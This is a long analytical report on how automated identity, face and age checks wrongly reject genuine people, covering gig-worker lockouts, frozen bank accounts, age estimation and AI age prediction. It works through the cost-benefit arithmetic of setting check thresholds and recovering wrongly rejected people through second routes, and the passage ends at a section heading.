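Uber blocked a courier in Sheffield after a selfie check in October 2020, according to a DESIblitz article based on WIRED's reporting. He regularly worked 16 hours a day, six or seven days a week, and had to borrow £1,000 to cover that month's bills. Uber reversed its decision after his union threatened to publicise the case.

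MIT Technology Review also surveyed 150 Uber drivers in India. Almost half said that a problem with a selfie had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a change in their appearance, such as a beard or a haircut, and another quarter blamed poor light. Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, was locked out for 48 hours after taking a selfie at dusk, and for a week after another a few days later. Other drivers described pulling over under streetlights to take the photo.

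The survey cannot show how common lockouts are among India's roughly 600,000 Uber drivers, because drivers who have had trouble are more likely to talk about it. Drivers may also be wrong about the cause. Uber said that at least two people review every mismatch and that it never deactivates anyone on face recognition alone. MIT Technology Review removed one driver's story from the article after the company responded.

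However, there is independent evidence that the software struggled with Indian photos. Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain ran four commercial face analysis tools on pictures of 32,184 Indian election candidates. The tool from Microsoft, whose technology Uber used, failed to find a face in more than 1,000 of the pictures, the worst result of the four. This figure measures failures to detect a face, so it doesn't show how often the tool would fail to match a driver to the right profile.

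Some Indian drivers also told the magazine that they had spent weeks trying to get their accounts unlocked. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers mostly relied on chat support, which handled deactivations poorly, and they wanted a deadline by which a person would take over the case.

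The American figures are larger, but they cover every reason for losing an account, from late deliveries to alleged assaults. In a Texas survey by Human Rights Watch (2025), more than a third of 127 platform workers said that a company had deactivated them at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, only about 20 people. Six of the seven companies in the study use face verification, but the survey did not count failed face checks separately.

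In the same survey, more than a third of the workers could not have covered an emergency bill of $400, so even a short lockout can do lasting damage. Human Rights Watch reports that one interviewee, Lucy M., fell behind on her rent after the delivery service Favor suspended her account for a week over a delivery she could prove she had made. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a Nairobi driver named Susan describes suspensions that get longer each time, starting with 24 hours and then three days. Neither case involved a face check, but a failed check stops a worker's income in the same way.

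Drivers in Washington State can formally appeal a deactivation. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study there in which platforms overturned 80% of the deactivations that drivers appealed. Like California's 78% for unemployment claims, that rate covers only people who appealed and can't be applied to those who did not. Seattle's rules based compensation for lost work on the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 12 weeks, or $200 a day if the platform did not supply or accept earnings records, plus 12% interest. At the flat rate, a driver locked out for 139 days, as Manjang was, would be owed $27,800 before interest.

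Drivers without such a procedure sometimes have to find someone with influence to help them. Uber reinstated several Chicago-area drivers after they went to a television station, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). Khafagy (2025) reports in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that most of the deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers surveyed by the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund had received no warning and could not appeal successfully.

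### When checks become daily

Deliveroo and Just Eat promised in mid-2025 to move to daily face checks, under pressure from the British government to stop riders from lending accounts to people with no right to work. Just Eat had been checking monthly, according to Biometric Update.

Frequency matters because each extra check is another chance to reject the right person. Suppose a check wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in a thousand, far fewer than in most of the tests described earlier, and that failures are independent:

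| Checks in a year | Riders wrongly rejected at least once | Riders wrongly rejected at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 1.2% | under 0.01% |
| 250 (every working day) | 22% | 2.6% |

If 100,000 genuine riders were checked daily, about 22,000 would wrongly fail at least once. Under a rule like Uber's in 2021, which closed an account after a second failure, about 2,600 would lose their accounts unless a reviewer or an appeal caught the mistake. In practice, the same people tend to fail repeatedly, so fewer riders would fail at all, but a larger share of those who did would fail twice.

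The Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* (July 2025) says that identity and right-to-work checks had already removed thousands of people from the platforms, but not how many of them were genuine account holders. Under the agreement, Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats receive the locations of asylum hotels to help them detect shared accounts. A rider who lives near one of these hotels could therefore look suspicious. Location was also one of the signals that counted against Manjang.

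### Banks: refused, frozen or closed

Banks use automated screens to check an applicant's identity before opening an account, and then to monitor the account for signs of fraud or money laundering. Only the first is an identity check in the strict sense. A money-laundering screen can block a customer whose identity nobody doubts, so figures for frozen and closed accounts include both customers who were misidentified and customers who were wrongly suspected of a crime.

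Regulators publish little about genuine people who fail identity checks when opening an account. In the closest available evidence, the GSA study by Fatima and colleagues, the best product rejected 10.5% of genuine people on one try. If two banks used different products with that error rate, and the failures were independent, about 1.1% of genuine applicants would fail at both. Applying to a second bank would help less if both banks used the same vendor or the applicant's ID photo was ten years old, because the second check could easily fail for the same reason.

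Some people will fail a certain kind of test at every bank that uses it. In 2023 Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack, could not open an account at India's ICICI Bank because its liveness check required her to blink. The bank made an exception after a public outcry. In 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to blink-based checks. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) discusses the ruling.

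Che's case also shows how little we can learn about such customers from published error rates. A liveness product from the British company iProov rejected 0.14% of genuine people in its certification test, but the certificate has no separate result for people with facial differences. In a survey of such people by the advocacy group Face Equality International, 58% of those who had tried passport e-gates, a related technology, said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never.

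In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged possible fraud in deposits. Customers lost access to all their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. People whose wages are paid into a frozen account lose access to that income, much as if they had lost their job.

Bank customers often cannot find out what went wrong. Anti-money-laundering laws restrict what a bank may tell a customer it has reported, so an innocent customer may not know what to explain. In Britain, a bank that asks the authorities for consent to a suspicious transaction may have to wait seven working days, and a further 31 days if they refuse. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked firms in 2023 why they closed accounts, suspected financial crime was among the most common reasons, but the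 firms' answers do not show whether those suspicions were correct.

One bank's mistaken refusal or closure can also lead other institutions to turn the customer away. Many US banks consult ChexSystems, an agency that keeps reports of closed or misused accounts for five years. In Britain, members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas can record a suspected fraudster in a shared database for up to six years. The customer then has to correct the shared record as well as persuade the bank.

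### Adults judged too young

An age check decides whether someone is old enough, without necessarily establishing who they are. Since 25 July 2025, Britain has required pornography sites, and services that carry certain other harmful material, to use highly effective age checks. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Brazil followed with a law in March 2026. A check can use an identity document, a bank or phone record, or software that estimates age from a selfie.

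Here the equivalent of a false rejection is to treat an adult, or in Australia anyone aged 16 or over, as too young. It happens most to people just over the limit. In NIST's 2024 tests of age estimation, the best algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos. Services that know this often require a face to look well over 18. If errors follow a bell curve with that average size, the effect of such a buffer is large:

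| Person's real age | Result that counts as a mistake | Must look 18 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | accepted | 30% | 1% |
| 18 | rejected | 50% | 96% |
| 22 | rejected | 15% | 78% |
| 25 | rejected | 4% | 50% |
| 30 | rejected | 0.1% | 10% |

These rates are calculated on the assumption that the software is equally accurate at every age. At these rates, a buffer protects children by sending most young adults to another method, so the outcome for a 20-year-old depends on whether that method works.

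NIST also found that the errors were almost always larger for women than for men. If the typical error for women were a fifth larger, a check that requires a face to look 25 would reject 14% of 30-year-old women and 10% of 30-year-old men. NIST compared people by region of birth, not skin tone. The Australian government's trial of age-check technology, published in 2025, found that some systems were less accurate near the age limits for women and for people who were not white. It concluded that the overall results were good enough for use.

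Most adults wrongly judged to be under age lose a few minutes and some privacy, because they have to show a document or card instead. Those with neither may lose access to lawful material altogether. Losing a social media account can matter more. A 17-year-old in Australia who is taken for 15 may lose contacts, messages and photos, and a small seller may lose customers. By January 2026, platforms in Australia had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they judged to belong to under-16s under the new rule. That total does not show how many of the accounts belonged to older people, and the Home Office's figure of thousands of riders has the same gap.

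### AI services that guess a user's age

AI companies have begun to estimate users' ages without asking for a face or a document. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it. Users classified as minors get a version with more restrictions on content such as sexual role play and graphic violence. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI applies the restricted version.

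An adult can undo the mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside vendor. This appeal is also a remote identity check, so someone whose face the check cannot read may fail again. The announcement did not include the rate at which adults are wrongly placed in the restricted version. Even a 1% error rate among 100 million adult users would wrongly restrict a million people.

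Behavioural signals probably produce different mistakes from face scans. A teacher who spends the evening on school exercises could be mistaken for a pupil, and a middle-aged adult with a new account has less history to offset a wrong guess. The NIST figures for age estimation come from face tests, so they don't measure either error.

In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use some of its advanced models through its programming interface to verify themselves with a government identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A genuine developer with no document from a supported country cannot pass, however clear the photograph. Most would lose features or have to rebuild on a competitor's model, but a small firm whose product depends on the blocked model could lose sales until it had rebuilt.

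### How the losses compare

A wrong rejection does the most damage when it stops a person's income at once and no other company offers the same work or service. Both can happen to platform workers. Human Rights Watch puts Uber's share of the US ride-hailing market at 76%, so a driver who moves to a competitor may find far fewer passengers.

| Setting | Can the person go elsewhere? | Does income stop at once? | Do other firms learn of it? | Time to recover |
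|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform work | Sometimes, often for less work | Yes | Not routinely for a failed selfie | Two days to several months in the cases above |
| Opening a bank account | Yes, but another bank may use the same check | Sometimes, if an employer needs an account for wages | Possibly, if the bank suspects fraud | Unmeasured |
| Frozen bank account | Only with new money | Yes, if wages go into it | Possibly, through fraud databases | Two weeks or more on average at Wells Fargo |
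| Age check on a website | Usually | Rarely | Usually not, unless sites share a vendor's result | Minutes with a valid document |
| AI service | Usually | Rarely, except for some developers | No established system | Minutes if the selfie or document works |

Formal data sharing is most developed in banking, but a rejection by one company can cause problems elsewhere even without it. The researcher Aditi Surie told MIT Technology Review that platforms in India increasingly help workers get car loans and household credit. A driver locked out of one app may therefore lose both the income needed to repay a loan and the record that would help them get another.

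## How strict should a gatekeeper be, and whose losses should count?

A gatekeeper should tighten its check only while the extra fraud losses it prevents exceed the extra harm to genuine people. Finding that point requires estimating how common fraud is and how much harm a wrong rejection does. Gatekeepers have good reason to study fraud, but the harm from wrong rejections often falls on someone else.

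### What a threshold costs

For any setting of a check, the expected cost per applicant is:

expected cost = (base rate of fraud × false acceptance rate × cost per fraud) + ((1 − base rate of fraud) × false rejection rate × cost per wrong rejection)

Suppose a million people apply and 1% of them are fraudulent. A lax setting rejects 2% of genuine people and accepts 20% of frauds. A strict setting rejects 12% of genuine people, within the range of the better products in the GSA study, and accepts 5% of frauds.

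| Setting | Frauds accepted | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000 | 0 |
| Lax | 2,000 | 19,800 |
| Strict | 500 | 118,800 |

The strict setting stops 1,500 more frauds than the lax one but turns away 99,000 more genuine people, or 66 for each extra fraud stopped. If each fraud costs $5,000, the strict setting saves an extra $7.5 million, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong rejection costs less than about $76 ($7.5 million ÷ 99,000). The lax setting is much easier to justify because, compared with no check, it stops 8,000 frauds and turns away 19,800 genuine people, so it is worthwhile if a wrong rejection costs less than about $2,020.

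Setting the expected costs of two settings equal gives the break-even cost of a wrong rejection:

break-even = cost per fraud × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (fall in false acceptance rate ÷ rise in false rejection rate)

The base rate has a very large effect, even when the two settings have the same error rates throughout:

| Base rate of fraud | Extra frauds stopped by the strict setting | Extra genuine people rejected | Genuine people per fraud | Break-even cost of a wrong rejection |
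|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 99,000 | 66 | $76 |
| 5% | 7,500 | 95,000 | 13 | $395 |
| 20% | 30,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 | $1,875 |

What the Social Security Administration found during its three-day hold is consistent with a fraud rate of at most one applicant in 55,000. At that rate, the break-even would be 14 cents. A setting that made sense for pandemic unemployment claims could therefore be indefensible for retirement claims, even with the same software.

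### Which applicants to accept

Software that produces a score allows a finer choice than lax or strict. Let p be the probability that an applicant with a particular score is fraudulent. Accepting that applicant has an expected cost of p × cost per fraud. Rejecting them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost per wrong rejection. Accepting is the cheaper choice when:

p ≤ cost per wrong rejection ÷ (cost per wrong rejection + cost per fraud)

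Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule and noted that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a fraud costs $5,000 and a wrong rejection costs $300, the gatekeeper should accept anyone whose probability of fraud is at most 5.7%. If the gatekeeper puts the cost of a wrong rejection at $10, the limit falls to 0.2%, and people who are 99.7% likely to be genuine will be turned away.

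Researchers who build such systems usually assume a ratio between the cost of a missed attack and the cost of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting cybersecurity alerts, assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much, so staff should escalate any alert with more than a 9.1% chance of being an attack. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for banking security, assumes a ratio of 50 to 1, which would lower the threshold to about 2% by the same formula, and warns that the ratio is not an estimate of banks' real losses. Choosing a ratio means deciding whose losses matter, and an engineer may make that decision by entering a default.

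The same score should also lead to different decisions in different places, because p depends on the base rate:

odds that the applicant is fraudulent = odds of fraud among all applicants × how many times more common the score is among fraudsters than among genuine people

If a score is five times as common among fraudsters as among honest applicants, an applicant with that score has a 4.8% chance of being fraudulent at a base rate of 1%, and a gatekeeper with the 5.7% limit should accept them. At a base rate of 20%, the chance is 56% and the gatekeeper should reject them. Elkan also gives a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes, which matters to anyone who buys a fraud score. If half the cases in the vendor's training data were fraudulent, an output of "90% likely to be fraud" corresponds to a probability of only 8.3% at a service where 1% of applicants are fraudulent.

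The limit should also depend on the amount at stake. In Elkan's illustration of card payments, a bank earns 2% of a legitimate purchase, loses the full amount of a fraudulent one, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer with a refusal and gains $20 by refusing a thief. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is at most 15%, and a $10,000 purchase only if it is at most 2%. *FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening online orders, uses a similar rule, in which the boundary between orders to accept and orders to investigate is a hyperbola in price and fraud score.

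A benefits agency should not copy the card rule. A shopper whose card fails can usually pay another way, but a genuine claimant whom the agency permanently refuses loses the whole benefit, the same sum a thief would have taken. If refusing a genuine claimant and paying a thief each cost $5,000, the limit is 50%, and the agency should reject only people who are more likely than not to be fraudulent. A claimant whose payment is only delayed loses less, so the right limit depends on how many wrongly rejected people eventually get their money.

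### When someone else pays

Now suppose that each wrong rejection costs the gatekeeper $10, mostly in calls and complaints, while the applicant loses $300. In the example with a million applicants and a base rate of 1%:

| Whose losses count | Cost of the lax setting | Cost of the strict setting | Cheaper setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper's only | $10.2 million | $3.7 million | Strict |
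| The gatekeeper's and the applicants' | $16.1 million | $39.3 million | Lax |

The strict setting saves the gatekeeper $6.5 million and costs genuine applicants $29.7 million. The gatekeeper can count its own costs accurately and still choose the strict setting, because those costs don't include the applicants' losses.

A business bears part of the loss when the person it turns away can go to a competitor. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) includes this loss in its formula for banks as an opportunity cost of false rejections, alongside fraud losses, the annoyance of extra checks and the exposure of private data. If a new customer is worth $400 in future profit, a bank facing the example above will choose the lax setting on its own, since $400 is well above $76. If the customer is worth $20, it will choose the strict one. Competition therefore protects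 profitable customers best, though people with small balances may need the account just as much. A delivery platform with plenty of riders waiting to join also loses little when it drops one.

A public agency has no competitors, so someone who fails California's check cannot claim Californian unemployment benefit from anybody else. Elkan recommends measuring all gains and losses from the same starting point, the situation before the decision. If an agency does that but counts only its own budget, refusing a genuine claimant saves as much as refusing a thief. The wrongful refusal shows up as a loss only if the agency also counts what the claimant loses.

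Outsourcing and one-sided rules can have the same effect. If a relying party pays its vendor for each check and penalises it only for fraud that gets through, the vendor gains by rejecting doubtful cases. Officials who expect a public inquiry into stolen money but not into unpaid claims also have reason to be strict. Bank of America cited its legal duty to prevent fraud when it refused to unfreeze benefit cards in California. Regulators later fined it over its handling of those accounts, which shows that the law can penalise wrong rejections too. In the example, charging the gatekeeper $66 or more for each wrong rejection would make it prefer the lax setting, if someone could count the wrong rejections.

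Gatekeepers can also be too lax for the same reason. Suppose 20% of applications are fraudulent and a lender makes $50 on each genuine customer. Each fraud costs $5,000, but the lender bears only $100 of that, and an insurer and the identity theft victim bear the rest. The lender stays lax because strictness would save it $3 million in fraud but lose it $4 million in profit. If everyone's losses counted, including $300 for each genuine applicant rejected, strictness would save $150 million and cost $28 million. Identity theft victims' losses do not appear in the lender's accounts because the victims never applied. California's unemployment agency was in a similar position in 2020, because federal money paid for the pandemic benefit.

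The losses counted for each fraud should therefore include the victim's time, debts and damaged credit record, just as the losses counted for each wrong rejection should include the applicant's rent.

### Does strictness deter fraud?

The formula treats the base rate as fixed, but thieves can choose where to apply. A thief will keep trying as long as the chance of success times the prize exceeds the cost of an attempt. With a $5,000 prize, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average under the lax setting and $250 under the strict one. If each attempt cost $400, only the strict setting would end the fraud.

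Deterrence adds less to the case for strictness than this suggests. The lax setting in the example lets through 2,000 frauds, so a strict setting that deterred every thief would save at most $10 million, and the break-even would rise from $76 to $101. If the lax service attracted three times as many thieves, the strict setting would stop 5,500 more frauds than the lax one, and the break-even would be about $278. Some of those thieves, however, would move to another bank or state, so the first gatekeeper would save money but total fraud might hardly change.

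The debit card study by Khetan and colleagues gives good evidence that having an identity check reduces fraud. They also argue that it is better to stop a payment than to pursue it later, because a convicted thief seldom has the money to repay. They cite research showing that requiring paperwork in advance was effective against fraudulent ambulance rides. But the study compared states with and without checks, not strict checks with lax ones, so it can't show whether the last few points of strictness do more good than harm.

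### AI forgery as a reason to tighten

Generative AI makes forged faces and documents cheaper, and vendors report rapid growth in attacks. Deepfake detections at the vendor Entrust rose 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Complete synthetic identities now sell for as little as $200 on criminal marketplaces, according to *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026). At that price, and with no other costs, even the strict setting in the example would no longer deter a thief, because an attempt is worth $250.

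Detections are an uncertain guide to fraud because they rise when a vendor gains customers or improves its detector, and they leave out the forgeries that succeed. Even if they measured attempts accurately, a 165% rise would take the example's base rate from 1% to 2.6%, and the break-even cost of a wrong rejection from $76 to about $201. If a wrong rejection costs $310 in all, the strict setting becomes worthwhile only at a base rate of about 4%.

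If an AI-forged video also gets the same face-match score as the real person, no threshold can separate the two, so tightening helps only if forgeries score lower than genuine applicants. Suppose such forgeries raise the false acceptance rate to 60% under the lax setting and 45% under the strict one. Fraud losses are then much higher under both, but the strict setting still stops only 1,500 more frauds, and its break-even is still $76.

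Many attacks now bypass the camera. In an injection attack, a criminal feeds the app a prepared video in place of the live picture, for example through a virtual camera. Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026), which announces a report by the African identity vendor Smile ID, reports more than 100,000 such attempts a month in 2025. It also attributes nearly 90% of that year's fraud blocks to signals from the vendor's software on the phone, rather than to image analysis alone. Smile ID sells that software, but the claim is plausible because an injected video can look perfect while the phone sending it looks odd.

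Adding a new signal can stop some of these attacks without rejecting many more genuine people. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) collected 375 recordings from 30 people of how a phone moves while its owner takes a selfie. They trained detectors on genuine recordings only, so that anything unusual would stand out, and tested them on 35 simulated attacks, including a phone lying on a table in front of a screen, a phone held up to another screen, and recordings with the wrong timing. One detector accepted 43.8% of the attacks and rejected no genuine recordings, while another accepted 32% of the attacks and rejected 2.4% of genuine recordings.

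If the first detector worked as well on the frauds that pass the lax setting, it would cut them from 2,000 to about 880. That is three quarters of the reduction the strict setting achieves, without its 99,000 extra rejections. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the volunteers all sat down and used the same model of phone, and the researchers say that an attacker who takes control of a real phone could keep its natural movement. The detectors also rejected every recording from a phone that lay still, so they might mistake a disabled applicant for an attacker if that person cannot hold the phone and props it on a stand.

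Stricter identity checks also do little to stop two kinds of fraud. The first happens after enrolment. Smile ID reports more than five times as many fraud attempts on existing accounts, at steps such as login and account recovery, as on new applications. The second involves real identities, as when someone lies about their income under their own name, which even the strictest face match won't detect. Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports research by the vendor Socure that AI is widening consumer fraud and that offenders use genuine identities to evade traditional checks.

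A more lasting response may be to check a document's digital signature instead of judging a photograph of the document. Electronic identity documents contain a chip with a portrait that the issuer has digitally signed, and software can verify the signature. According to Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, Congress, the Treasury and NIST are advancing cryptographic forms of identity. A signature check has no middle range in which a worn card looks like a fake one, so it could reduce both false rejections and false acceptances at that step. People without such a document would still need another way to prove their identity.

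### Does hassle screen out the undeserving?

Some economists argue that an inconvenient process can be useful because people who need the money least will not bother. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, called such inconveniences ordeals, meaning burdens with no value in themselves that a person must bear to qualify. In their example, one claimant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that lowers each claimant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second, while the first still applies and ends up 89 units better off.

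The argument holds only if the burden is substantially harder on the wrong applicants than on the right ones, and the programme uses the savings well. In the paper's main model, a restriction on the recipient's earnings leaves the recipient better off only because it deters impostors and so allows a bigger payment. If a government keeps what it saves by making claims harder, genuine claimants bear the burden without getting a bigger benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a case where the ordeal went wrong. A girl with viral encephalitis could get public health cover only by staying in hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her.

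Later evidence is mixed, and the results often depend on the stage at which people meet the burden. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, tested the effect of helping first-time applicants to SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Over nine months, 6% of a control group enrolled, compared with 11% of people who received information and 18% of those who received information and assistance. The people who enrolled because of the help were less sick and received lower benefits than the average enrollee in the control group. The ordinary difficulty of applying had therefore mostly kept out people with less need, as the theory predicts.

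SNAP recipients must complete an interview by the end of the month to keep their benefits. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2019) found that recipients given an interview late in the month were 20% less likely to renew than those given one at the start, and that the effect was larger for needier cases. Most people who lost benefits because of the interview date later reapplied successfully, so they had been eligible all along.

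Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, found both patterns in Indiana. In 2007 the state hired IBM to replace local caseworkers with websites and call centres, and the new system reached two thirds of counties before the state halted it in 2009. The system tolerated fewer errors and left people waiting on the phone. After a year, enrolment in these counties was lower than in the others by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash welfare and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Less needy people dropped out at the application stage and needier people at renewal. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the system had gone.

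Wu and Meyer's explanation is that burdens deter both the least needy, who don't bother, and the most needy, who can't cope, and that more of the least needy are present at the application stage. If that is right, repeated checks on people who already receive a benefit are likely to do more harm than a single check at the start.

Even at the application stage, burdens can screen out the wrong people. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) find that when the Social Security Administration closed local offices, applications for disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. The closures therefore disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified. The declines were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. An appendix shows that the theory of ordeals, which usually predicts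 that burdens screen out people with less need, predicts the opposite if a burden is hardest on people with low ability, for instance because it takes concentration as well as time.

Two further studies measure the effects of shutting people out. Shepard and Wagner (2022), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that one small extra step cut enrolment in a health insurance programme by 33%, and that the people it kept out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Healthy people may value insurance less, but they are cheap to insure, so excluding them saves little. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026) used records from five states to study work requirements in SNAP, and found that they cut participation by 7% without getting more people into work. The requirements disproportionately removed people on low incomes, and their social costs exceeded the savings.

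None of these burdens was a selfie check, and the theory fits identity fraud badly. Nichols and Zeckhauser's impostors were people with better options who might pretend to be poor, and whose time was valuable. A professional thief can prepare hundreds of applications with software, and so spends less effort on each dollar claimed than a genuine claimant does. A false rejection also differs from an ordeal because effort may not overcome it. People who want the money badly enough will fill in a long form or wait in a queue, but determination cannot sharpen a blurred camera or help a blind applicant centre their face. The check then favours applicants with good phones and good light, who are probably less in need.

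### Need, irreversibility and unequal burdens

The case for leniency begins with need, because a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example assumes this by measuring the value of consumption with a logarithm. On that scale, a family living on $1,000 a month that loses $500 suffers as much as about 4,200 taxpayers with $6,000 a month would, in total, if each paid one extra dollar (6,000 × ln 2 ≈ 4,200). A gatekeeper that accepted this weighting would count the family's $500 loss at roughly eight times its face value.

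Giving more weight to the losses of people in need can also support stricter checks, because thieves use poor people's names too. This weighting favours genuine claimants over taxpayers, but does not automatically favour them over victims of identity theft.

Irreversibility is a stronger argument, because a small number of permanent losses can account for most of the average loss. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant loses $150 if the money comes late and $5,000 if it never comes. The average loss is then about $300 if 3% never get their money, and $1,120 if 20% never do. The higher figure would justify the strict setting only at a base rate above about 13%. Staged checks and second routes can therefore change the right threshold by changing how many rejections become permanent.

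Money paid to a thief is also mostly gone for good, as Khetan and colleagues stress. But a government can spread a $5,000 loss across millions of taxpayers, while an evicted family cannot spread its loss. A small lender or an individual victim is more like the family than the government, so irreversibility is a reason for leniency mainly where the payer is large.

The expected-cost formula also adds up wrong rejections as if they fell on people at random, although in practice the same people tend to fail repeatedly. It gives the same total cost whether two wrong rejections fall on one person or on two, but someone with neither a bank account nor a benefit is probably worse off than two people who each lack one.

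*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the published version of the fingerprint study in Jharkhand, India, estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms, in a programme serving about 15 million people. Corruption also fell. Whether the reforms were worth it depends on how one weighs the money that dishonest shopkeepers no longer took against the meals that eligible families missed.

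Unequal burdens do not necessarily call for a looser threshold for everybody. If a product rejects more Black applicants because it handles dark images badly, loosening its threshold will let in more fraud and still leave a gap in rejection rates. Replacing the product may reduce both. The case for a looser threshold is stronger when the gatekeeper has no better product and no workable second route.

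### Should groups have separate thresholds?

A face matcher's score can mean different things for different groups, so a single threshold can treat them unequally. In the earlier hypothetical example, pairs of photos from group B scored 0.08 higher than pairs from group A, whether or not they showed the same person. Choosing a separate threshold for group B has these effects:

| Group and photos | Threshold | False non-match rate | False match rate |
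|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| B, good photos | 0.64 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| B, good photos | 0.72 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| B, badly lit selfies | 0.64 | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| B, badly lit selfies | 0.60 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| B, badly lit selfies | 0.72 | 30.9% | 0.1% |

With good photos, raising group B's threshold to 0.72 gives both groups identical error rates. Bad light brings the scores of genuine people and impostors closer together, and then no threshold for group B can match group A on both errors. If the gatekeeper equalises false rejections, an impostor is about 50 times as likely to pass in group B as in group A (calculated from the unrounded rates). If it equalises false acceptances instead, it rejects almost a third of group B's genuine applicants.

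The best argument for separate score thresholds for different groups is that the decision rule concerns the probability of fraud, not the score itself. If a score of 0.70 is strong evidence of a match for one group and weak evidence for another, a shared threshold holds them to different standards of proof.

That reasoning becomes much less attractive if the gatekeeper also includes each group's base rate of fraud in the formula. Members of a group with more recorded fraud would then need better evidence than other people to prove who they are, because of what strangers had done. The recorded rates may also be wrong. Suppose that 1% of applicants in each of two groups are fraudulent and the check catches 80% of them, but it rejects 5% of genuine people in the first group and 15% in the second. A gatekeeper that counts every rejection as fraud will record rates of 5.8% and 15.7%. If it then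 tightens the second group's threshold, it will reject more genuine people in that group and record an even higher fraud rate.

Separate thresholds also require the gatekeeper to know which group an applicant belongs to. Most identity documents do not state race. If applicants declare it themselves, an impostor can choose the group with the loosest threshold, and if software guesses it from the face, the guess adds another source of error. People of mixed ancestry may fit no category. Thresholds that vary with the lighting avoid these problems, but an impostor could dim the room to get a looser one.

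A gatekeeper can get most of the benefit without sorting people by race. It can adjust each face's score by comparing the face with those of a set of strangers, as Geradts did, although that method still needs testing in identity checks. It can also ask the applicant to find better light and try again. In the example, a well-lit selfie lowers a group B member's chance of rejection from 6.7% to 0.1% at the same threshold.

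## Can a second route recover the people wrongly rejected?

A second route can recover more than half of the genuine people whom an automated check rejects, judging by the best available figures. It does least for people who cannot travel, wait or find another document, many of whom also failed the first check.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Three rates determine how many genuine people stay excluded:

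final exclusion rate = first-time rejection rate × (1 − share who try the second route × share of those who succeed)

If 12% of genuine people fail the first check, 60% of them try a second route and 80% of those succeed, the final exclusion rate is 0.12 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.80), or 6.2%. The second route recovers 48% of those wrongly rejected. Even if everyone who tried it succeeded, 4.8% of genuine people would still be excluded, because 40% of those rejected never try it.

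| Genuine applicants | Fail the first check | Try the second route | Succeed there | Stay excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 12% | 60% | 80% | 6.2% |
| People who can't easily travel or wait | 12% | 30% | 80% | 9.1% |
| The same, with fewer documents | 12% | 30% | 50% | 10.2% |
| People who can't easily travel or wait and fail the first check more often | 20% | 30% | 80% | 15.2% |

The people in the second row are 1.7 times as likely as most people to fail the first check, but 2.4 times as likely to stay excluded. The second route helps both groups but widens the relative gap between them. If one applicant in ten were in the second row and the rest in the first, the overall rate would be 6.5%, which barely reflects this gap.

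A second route also gives fraudsters another chance. Suppose the automated check accepts 5% of them, 60% of the rest try the second route, and 10% of those succeed. The false acceptance rate for the whole process rises to 10.7%. With a million applicants, 1% of them fraudulent, the second route recovers about 57,000 genuine people and lets in 570 more fraudsters, or 100 genuine people for each fraudster. In the earlier example, loosening the threshold from strict to lax recovered only 66 for each fraudster, so the second route does better on these figures, before counting the cost of staff.

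### Retries, other documents and official records

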